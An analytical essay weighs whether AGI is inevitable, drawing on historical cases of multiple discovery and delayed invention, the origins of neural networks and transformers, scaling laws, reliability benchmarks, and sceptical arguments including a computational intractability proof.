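Neither Alzheimer's research nor AGI research has an agreed theory of exactly what goes wrong in the disease or what a system needs to be generally intelligent. In both fields, most of the money has gone to one leading approach. But amyloid drugs gave patients almost no benefit for twenty years, while AI models have become more capable nearly every year, which is much better evidence that the leading AI approach is at least partly right. HIV drugs have taken much of the market for an HIV vaccine, and cheaper, narrower AI systems could take much of AGI's market in the same way if they can do most of what customers want.

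Fusion and AGI each have a natural example, the Sun and the brain, that shows the goal is physically possible, and both need very expensive machines. The Sun has been of limited help to engineers because it holds its fuel together with gravity, which no power plant can do. The brain may be a similarly limited guide to building AGI. Fusion researchers also made steady, measurable progress for decades without selling any electricity, so such progress does not guarantee a product. AI companies, however, already have products and don't depend on legislators to renew their budgets every year.

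Haber–Bosch looks like the most encouraging precedent, because AI developers can also use equations to predict what a bigger investment will achieve. Scaling laws, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2020, predict how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as it gets more computing power and data. But Haber's equations predicted the yield of ammonia, the product BASF wanted to sell, while no equation yet predicts how much computing power it takes to match a well-educated adult.

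Driverless cars are the closest match to AGI. Their developers used many of the same methods as today's AI companies, had human drivers as proof that the task was possible, and gave impressive demonstrations more than a decade before they had a dependable service. AGI developers could face the same long gap, and perhaps a longer one, because a robotaxi company can choose its cities and avoid roads its cars can't handle. An AI company that limited its system to the tasks it does reliably might have an excellent business, but it would not have AGI.

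## Whether inventions appear once their preconditions exist

Someone who believes that AGI is inevitable can accept that money has not cured Alzheimer's disease or built a fusion plant, and reply that the necessary knowledge and tools don't exist yet. On this view, once they do exist, insights follow almost automatically, and if one person misses an insight, someone else soon finds it. The main evidence is multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery at about the same time.

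### The evidence from multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, though nobody can know it in advance. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who mostly agrees with them, quotes their example of the electric railway in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009). At least six men claimed to have invented it, and Ogburn and Thomas thought it was bound to appear once there were railways and electric motors.

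In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work). Scientists who learn that a rival has published usually drop the work, so a second discovery that was months away never happens. Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished when he died, and others later rediscovered them.

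Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Markets can help meet the second condition because profit attracts investigators. Merton used the problem of finding a ship's longitude to show how practical needs direct scientists' attention, but he thought that specific discoveries depended mainly on the state of science. The British government offered up to £20,000 for a solution to the longitude problem in 1714, but nearly fifty years passed before astronomers with lunar tables and the clockmaker John Harrison each had a method that worked.

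Barnett and colleagues rely on three cases in which people independently invented the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found a way to make aluminium by using electricity to split aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, and this process still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Accounts differ on which lawyer filed first, but the world would have had telephones either way.

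Kelly has a better example, because wartime secrecy kept the researchers apart. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. The teams used different notation and assumptions but reached the same underlying result. But even these teams had a common starting point, because German chemists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939. The example is good evidence that capable people will take the next step from a known breakthrough, but it provides little evidence about how reliably breakthroughs arrive.

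### How common multiple discovery is

To measure how often more than one person comes up with the same invention, we need a list of inventions that wasn't chosen for having several inventors. Brian Potter used such a list in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), taking about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, at least one other person had described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72, or 38 percent, someone else had succeeded or come close. The rate was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and did not clearly change over time.

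Potter's 38 percent is a lot of duplication, but much less than some legal scholars and sociologists have supposed. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Potter's figure probably understates how many inventions had a potential second inventor because, as Merton argued, rivals give up when they lose. But it also includes near-successes, and Potter admits that it is often hard to tell whether two inventors were independent.

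The rate is far lower for ordinary research. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, compares several studies and estimates a rate of 2 to 3 percent for a typical scientific paper. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 percent of proteins. If a discoverer abandons an idea and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the idea has a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being unknown twenty years later. Clancy thinks important ideas attract many more people. At a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance of an idea remaining unknown for twenty years would be only 12 percent.

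The Cold War provides a rough check on these numbers, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and no American he asked could help. When the barriers came down, he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Clancy suspects that the most important results were either found on both sides or crossed from one to the other, but nobody seems to have tested this systematically.

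To apply Clancy's rates to AGI, suppose it still needs five separate, feasible ideas, each with a 10 percent chance per year of turning up. The chance of having all five is 52 percent after twenty years and 93 percent after forty. If hardly anyone sees the importance of one of them, so that its chance is only 2.5 percent a year, the chance of having all five falls to 24 percent after twenty years and 60 percent after forty. Clancy considers such ideas, which look important only in retrospect, the most fragile part of scientific progress.

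### What the lists leave out

A list of multiple discoveries includes only things that were discovered, so it omits feasible things that nobody found and infeasible things that many people looked for.

The historian Derek de Solla Price gave a rough idea of how many feasible things might be missing in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 ripe apples. If an apple attracts $\mu$ hands on average, the probability that exactly $k$ hands reach for it is approximately

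$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}.$$

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide. Here $\mu$ is 1, so about 184 apples have two hands reaching for them and 61 have three. Merton's list was close to this, with 179 pairs and 51 triples. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found the same kind of pattern in 1,546 cases, and Kelly takes it as evidence that inventors are largely interchangeable.

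But the same formula implies that 368 of the 1,000 apples have one hand reaching for them and another 368 have none. If discovery works like this, more than half of all discoveries have a single discoverer, and more than a third of the discoveries that were ready to be made go unmade. Nobody can check those two figures directly because Merton's list covers only multiples, so the model is suggestive at best.

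A determinist can answer that a missed apple stays on the tree. If equally many people try again, only about 5 percent of the apples will be left after three rounds. This supports the claim that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying, but it concedes that discoveries may not appear promptly. It also assumes that the discovery is possible. People in China, India, the Islamic world and Europe spent centuries trying to turn cheap metals into gold by chemistry, and if it had been possible, it would now be a famous example of multiple discovery. Potter sensibly counts only attempts that could plausibly have worked, and gives alchemy as an example he would exclude, but nobody can apply that rule to AGI in advance. Several companies are trying to build AGI, which shows that they all find the goal attractive, but they could all be wrong about how to reach it.

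### Inventions that came late

If inventions follow quickly from their preconditions, there should be few long delays. Potter also tested this by asking the AI model Claude how early each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier. For example, powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power, and such engines appeared around 1880. An aeroplane was feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

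Potter's study is the best evidence for the determinist view because it compares the date of each invention with an estimate of when it became possible. But the estimates rely on hindsight. Someone who knows how the Wrights built their aeroplane will naturally list the parts they used as preconditions, which tends to move the estimate closer to the actual date. The sample also includes only things that people eventually invented.

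Some of the exceptions were very simple. Potter found that the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom fairly late. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up some paper, which doctors could have done centuries earlier. Asterisk describes a historical "tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies and the connections between them, which includes another surprisingly late invention, the hourglass. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

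In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford (2022) points out that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility, so a delay is puzzling only when both were present. Low demand may explain why the hourglass was invented late, since people already had water clocks, but it cannot explain the delay in anaesthesia. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and for the next four decades people inhaled it at parties while surgeons operated on conscious patients. Then three Americans, Crawford Long, Horace Wells and William Morton, tried ether or nitrous oxide on patients between 1842 and 1846.

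Anaesthesia is thus a classic multiple discovery that came at least forty years late. Lists of multiple discoveries don't show such delays, because they record only how close together in time the discoveries were. Barnett and colleagues treat simultaneous discovery as a sign that technologies emerge soon after they become possible, but discoveries can coincide for other reasons, such as a change in fashion or in what doctors think patients should have to endure.

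AGI as a goal is in no danger of this kind of neglect. Thousands of researchers are pursuing it with more money than any of these inventors had, so Merton's second condition clearly holds. But they could overlook an idea that AGI needs, either because it seems to have little to do with AGI or because it seems unpromising while the leading approach is doing well.

### Isolated civilizations

The other historical argument in Barnett and colleagues' essay compares the Aztecs with the Spanish who invaded in 1519. The two peoples' ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigated farmland, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency, monarchs, bureaucrats and armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a society often has only one efficient way to solve a problem.

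*Technocalvinism*, a reply by Drago, the co-founder of a rival AI start-up, disputes both the examples and the inference. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilizations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on small toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built wide, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals.

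The lack of draught animals is still a good partial explanation, since a cart is far less useful without an ox, and llamas lived thousands of miles away in the Andes. But this explanation supports Drago's view as much as his opponents', because if useful wheels require oxen, two societies with similar knowledge can end up with different technologies depending on which animals live nearby. The toys show that a society can invent something without putting it to practical use, which is consistent with Bostrom's completion conjecture.

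Roman concrete is a weaker counterexample. Builders lost the skill of making it after the Roman Empire declined, and Drago says it took nearly two millennia to recreate it. A determinist can reply that Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement in 1824 and that modern builders can make any structure the Romans could. People eventually met the need another way, as the determinist would predict. Still, the example shows that people can lose a technology for more than a thousand years when the society that supports it falls apart, which matters to anyone claiming that AGI will come soon whatever happens.

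Even the similarities support the inevitability claim less than they seem to. Mesoamerican cities appeared two or three thousand years after the first cities of Mesopotamia. Only three or four societies invented writing independently, according to Asterisk's tech tree, and most societies that used it got it from another. By 1519 the Spanish had iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. The comparison supports the claim that societies tend to develop some basic technologies in a similar order, but it gives no reason to expect them to do so at around the same time.

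Drago also calls the determinist thesis unfalsifiable. If a technology takes a long time to appear, determinists can say that not enough time has passed, or that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of the essay, because Barnett and colleagues never say how long a delay would prove them wrong. But determinists can make the thesis testable by naming a technology's preconditions and a deadline before anyone knows the result. Potter's estimates of feasible dates are a step towards such a test, and on the whole they favour the determinists.

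### Small groups and chance events

Other critics object that a few people and events can change history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war, which would have prevented the development of chatbots forty years later. Barnett and colleagues could reply that their thesis holds only "to a first approximation" and assumes that civilization survives. That is reasonable, but inevitability then depends on lucky escapes like this one.

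More often, small differences change how a technology develops and who benefits. The Chinese inventor Bi Sheng made movable type around 1040, four centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters, so movable type mattered much less in China than in Europe. Kelly writes that two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented the transistor in 1948, a couple of months after Bell Labs. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while American companies invested heavily and came to dominate the industry.

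*Water Above the Ocean*, by the blogger Keller, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but makes a similar point about Barnett and colleagues' stream metaphor. Not all water has reached the ocean, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Britain was going to lose its empire sooner or later, but Canada's gradual independence was very different from the partition of India, which displaced millions. These examples are persuasive evidence that the path matters, but much weaker evidence that the technology would never have arrived, since Bell Labs had the transistor anyway and printing did spread.

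### Where the ideas behind today's AI came from

In one example from AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later, in 2022. But computing power was only one precondition. The others were ideas, which took much longer to develop and were mostly paid for by people who were not expecting a profit from AGI. Barnett and colleagues could also work out how much computing power GPT-4 needed only because GPT-4 exists, and nobody can yet do the same for AGI.

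Neural networks began as publicly funded research. In the late 1950s, the US Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network that learned to classify simple images. Interest fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of single-layer networks like this one in 1969. Training networks with several layers required backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at a version in the mid-1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986, with funding from the Navy and a charitable foundation.

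Backpropagation is as clear a case of independent invention by several people as the telephone, so if one of them had not found it, another almost certainly would have. But finding it was not enough, because networks were still too small and slow to beat other methods at most tasks. Companies paid for some of the work that followed. At AT&T's Bell Labs, LeCun's group built networks that read handwritten cheques, but AT&T wanted a cheque reader rather than a general intelligence. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research charity that gets much of its money from governments, began funding a small programme under Hinton that brought together many of the remaining neural network enthusiasts, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

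This persistence would have been the hardest thing to replace. Other people knew the methods, but few wanted to spend a career on them. If Hinton and his colleagues had given up in the 1990s, faster computers and larger datasets would probably have led someone to try again, perhaps five or ten years later than 2012. That is a guess, and the delay could easily have been longer, because they would have had to relearn many practical tricks.

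The graphics chips are a clearer case, because gamers paid for decades of improvements. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software intended mainly for scientists and engineers that let programmers use the chips for other kinds of calculation. Expected profit from AGI played no noticeable part. Once the chips were easy to program, several groups used them for neural networks. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported in 2009 that some training ran up to 70 times faster, and in 2011 a Swiss team under Jürgen Schmidhuber won a traffic-sign recognition contest with networks trained on graphics chips. So if Hinton's students had not won the 2012 image contest, another group would probably have had similar success within a year or two. The chips might have taken much longer to develop without a games industry to pay for them.

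Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Advertising paid their salaries, and they tested the design on translation. It relies on attention, a way for a network to weigh the relevance of each word to the others, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had introduced for translation in 2014. Facebook researchers published a different fast translation network a month before the transformer paper. Without the Google team, somebody would probably have built something close to a transformer within a few years, though possibly a less efficient one.

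Drago argues that publishing the transformer was not the most profitable thing Google could have done. In hindsight this looks right, since the paper helped OpenAI become a serious competitor. But in 2017 the best researchers expected to publish, and a company that forbade it would have had trouble hiring them, so publishing served Google's interests more than it now seems. If Google had kept the design secret, rivals would have had to discover it themselves or hire someone who knew it, which would probably have delayed them by a year or more.

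OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Its donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from others. Drago mistakenly treats the full pledge as a donation, but the main point, that people who expected no return funded OpenAI, still holds because donations paid for the first GPT model in 2018. Between January and October 2018, OpenAI and three other groups, including Google and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, separately published language systems that learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being adapted to particular tasks.

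OpenAI did not rely mainly on donations for long. In 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, with AGI as the stated goal. Expected profit from AGI was now paying for research, including the computing power for GPT-3 and its successors. DeepMind, an earlier and partial example, was open about wanting to build AGI when it raised money from investors in 2010, but some of them may have cared more about the project, or about keeping an eye on it, than about profit.

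Labs other than OpenAI also had the idea of spending heavily on scale. In 2017, more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws, researchers at Baidu showed that the errors of neural networks fall predictably with more data. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had been testing its own chatbot, LaMDA, for over a year, and Anthropic had a version of Claude that it had chosen not to release. Without ChatGPT, another company would probably have released a successful public chatbot within a year or two.

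Drago thinks decisions like these brought AGI decades closer. The rival efforts suggest that the more recent decisions each saved a year or two. The older work on neural networks and graphics chips more plausibly saved decades, because the Navy, Canadian taxpayers and video game buyers paid for it when almost nobody was offering money for AGI.

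## The scientific questions still open on the way to AGI

The inevitability claim is much stronger if AGI needs no more ideas like backpropagation or the transformer, because companies already know how to improve models by spending more. If AGI needs even one more such idea, companies are paying for a search that could take anywhere from one year to fifty.

### What money can buy through scaling

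For most of AI's history, a company that wanted a better system had to wait until somebody had a better idea. Scaling changed that for language models. Such a model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to the formula

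$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The DeepMind team estimated $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28.

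Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the minimum. Making both numbers ten times as large takes about a hundred times the computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81, which halves the avoidable error to 0.12. The improvement is expensive but predictable, and a company can fit the curve on small models before asking investors to pay for a large one.

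*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes the scaling hypothesis as the view that larger models, more data and more computing power, perhaps with some changes in design, will lead to systems that approach general intelligence. Its best-known defence is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods exploiting computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

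The formula can't confirm this hypothesis, because a low average loss on text doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Developers are also running short of new text. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that they would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Partly for this reason, companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check millions of attempts, which isn't possible for a task like running a school.

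### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends. It can use anything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but it keeps nothing once that text is gone. Unless someone gives it notes from earlier sessions, it starts each new one without the kind of experience that makes a new employee better at a job over six months.

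The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, but neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it soon forgot how to add one. The problem persists in large models. In 2025 researchers at MIT built a system called SEAL, in which a model writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. The model later answered 47 percent of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

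Good notes may reduce a model's need to learn by changing its parameters. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when its software preserved its reasoning between requests, so a model can adapt quite well within a task while its parameters stay fixed. Adapting over a year in a job is harder, because the notes grow long and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down.

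### Learning from few examples

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Many skeptics think this difference shows that people learn in a way AI researchers have not yet discovered.

Evolution gave the child a head start, but the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with the brain, so it can't contain anything like the detail in a trained model. Defenders of current methods can make a stronger case by starting the comparison after training. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model can pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, and Astra's puzzle scores show that this ability has improved enormously. A company also pays for the original training only once, and can then run as many copies as it likes.

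The difference still matters when a task is unlike anything in the training data and little data about it exists. A factory engineer may have seen the plant's one unusual machine fail only twice. Whether a model can learn enough from two failures probably depends on how much the machine resembles others described in the training data.

### Reliability and Humanity's First Exam

Models can now do many very hard things, yet they still make mistakes that a child would not. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote graduate-level questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and the organizers rejected any that leading models could answer. GPT-4o got 2.7 percent right when the test came out in early 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

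In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the opposite kind of test, with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, needed no special knowledge, and would make a leading model look absurd for failing it. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

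The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three variations that change things like the wording, objects or layout. This lets the researchers measure a model's best performance separately from its consistent performance. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family given several tries. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variations, their average fell to 85.8 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4 percent. The weakest model's consistent performance was 80 percentage points below its best.

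The researchers deliberately chose questions that some model had gotten wrong, so the 14 percent failure rate doesn't show how often the best models fail at simple tasks in general. Most people can do each task, but one person wouldn't necessarily get all of them right every time. The gap between models and people is also far smaller for the strongest models than for the weakest, as supporters of scaling would expect. Still, an employer who has to check everything a worker does saves little by hiring that worker, so even a small remaining gap could keep AI out of many jobs.

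Small error rates matter much more on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$ and never corrects its mistakes, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $q^n$. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it would finish a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it would finish 90 percent of the time. Catching and correcting errors helps a lot, which is one reason AI has progressed so fast in programming, where a model can test its code by running it.

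METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares how often a model completes a software task with how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people more than ten hours, but an 80 percent chance only on tasks that take about an hour. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 percent figure would have been about a third of its 50 percent figure. It was about a tenth, so some fairly short tasks probably contained a step that the model could not do at all. Anthropic and its rivals have since released stronger models, but a developer who wants to replace workers still needs models that can complete longer tasks 80 percent of the time, and then 99 percent of the time.

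### Seeing and acting in the physical world

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues also found that more reasoning time helped models much less with images than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that a model first converts an image into a limited set of numbers, and if that step loses a detail such as the steam above a mug, further reasoning can't recover it.

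Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the world works. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

But most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what the child saw a second earlier, so the byte counts are a poor measure of what there is to learn. People who are blind from birth also become generally intelligent, although they learn about the physical world through touch and movement, which language models lack.

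Machines can learn some physics from video. V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded 65 to 80 percent of the time. That rate is impressive for so little robot data, but far too low for a factory. A system could count as AGI without a robot body, but it would need good vision.

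### Originality

It has become very hard to argue that a system trained to predict existing text can't produce anything new. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had guided research on hard computing problems since 1999. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

It is still unclear whether models can be equally original when nobody has stated the problem precisely and no computer can check the answer. Darwin, for example, had to decide what needed explaining before he could explain it. But very few well-educated adults have had an idea like Darwin's, so AGI doesn't require one. This kind of originality matters more to people who expect AI to make the discoveries still needed for AGI.

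### How much leading researchers think is missing

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is probably the most prominent person who thinks that present methods and more scaling will be enough, or very nearly enough. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer. He means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a much higher bar than AGI. His main evidence is that AI's abilities have improved smoothly for a decade, while critics repeatedly said that progress had hit a wall. This is a good reason to expect further improvement, but a weaker one to expect it in abilities that nobody has measured for long, such as learning a job over a year.

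Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the neural network boom in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, thinks current models lack something important. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive within five to 20 years.

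LeCun is more pessimistic about language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that develops world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a position between Amodei's and Sutskever's. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. Yet by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. Someone who believes that ideas are missing can therefore still expect AGI very soon, if they think researchers are about to find those ideas.

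Ray Kurzweil's general argument for that kind of confidence, as Fisher and Severini explain it, is that each technology eventually levels off but a new one then takes over, producing "a cascade of S-curves" that adds up to exponential growth. Computer hardware fits this pattern well, since transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. But no supersonic airliner replaced Concorde after its last flight in 2003, so a new technology doesn't always take over when an old one levels off.

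### Larson, and Landgrebe and Smith

Other critics think AGI is out of reach for present methods, or for any machine. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Some concern tasks that no computer could perform. Others concern tasks that would take too long, that a machine could not learn from data, or that a particular design cannot represent. According to the last group of arguments, it is a mistake even to describe a machine as thinking or understanding.

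The computer scientist Erik Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that ordinary understanding constantly depends on abduction, which means guessing the best explanation of something surprising. A doctor uses abduction when an odd mixture of symptoms suggests a rare disease. Larson argues that machine learning is a form of induction, which means generalizing from examples, and that nobody knows how to get from induction to abduction. He doesn't claim that AGI is impossible, but he thinks nobody is entitled to call it inevitable while the route to it is unknown.

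Vernor Vinge took almost the opposite view. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote in 1983 that the process that would lead to the Singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Larson has the stronger case about certainty, because if nobody knows what AGI requires, nobody can be sure that researchers will find it.

Larson's account of what current methods lack has held up less well. In a 2025 Microsoft study, an AI system worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. It diagnosed 85.5 percent correctly. Experienced doctors, who could not consult books or colleagues, diagnosed 20 percent correctly. If diagnosis requires abduction, either machines can now do it or another method works very well in its place. Larson could also be right that nobody knows the route to AGI even if developers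 are already on it, since engineers often build things before anyone can explain why they work.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, makes the much stronger claim that nobody can write equations that predict the system behind human intelligence well enough to reproduce it on a computer. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system in its surroundings. Such systems constantly exchange energy with their environment, the interactions between their parts change, and their future behaviour need not resemble their past. Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning can't avoid this problem because it needs examples that represent what will happen later, and complex systems keep producing situations unlike those in any sample.

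Landgrebe and Smith's premise about prediction is plausible, since nobody can predict exactly what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But AGI only has to do cognitive tasks as well as a person, not reproduce any particular person, just as an aeroplane can fly without a model of a bird's nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that coping with new situations is itself the task. The dispute is then about how well machines generalize, and experiments have to settle it. People are complex systems too, and they cope with new situations, so such situations can't be impossible to handle merely because they are hard to predict.

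Bakshi makes a similar argument from 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that none of them reduces to the others, and concludes that neither scaling nor any single advance in design can produce AGI. But one process can produce several things that need separate explanations. Evolution, for example, produced language, law and markets, although nobody can reduce economics to biology.

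### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The most precise argument against AGI is a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from data on how people behave. It assumes that her data contain no errors, that she can use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and that a program capable of the job exists.

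They describe each situation $s$ as a string of $n$ ones and zeros, and each behaviour as a string too. $B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that a person might show in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like, and $\epsilon(n)$ is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations get more complex. So the program only has to do slightly better than guessing, and Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time.

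The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could solve the puzzle quickly by running the method several times on the examples and testing the resulting programs on new ones. She would conclude that a perfect program exists if any of them beat chance, and that none exists otherwise.

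But Hirahara (2022) had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this puzzle is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast way to solve an NP-hard problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly, including thousands for which people have tried and failed to find fast methods. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists and that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

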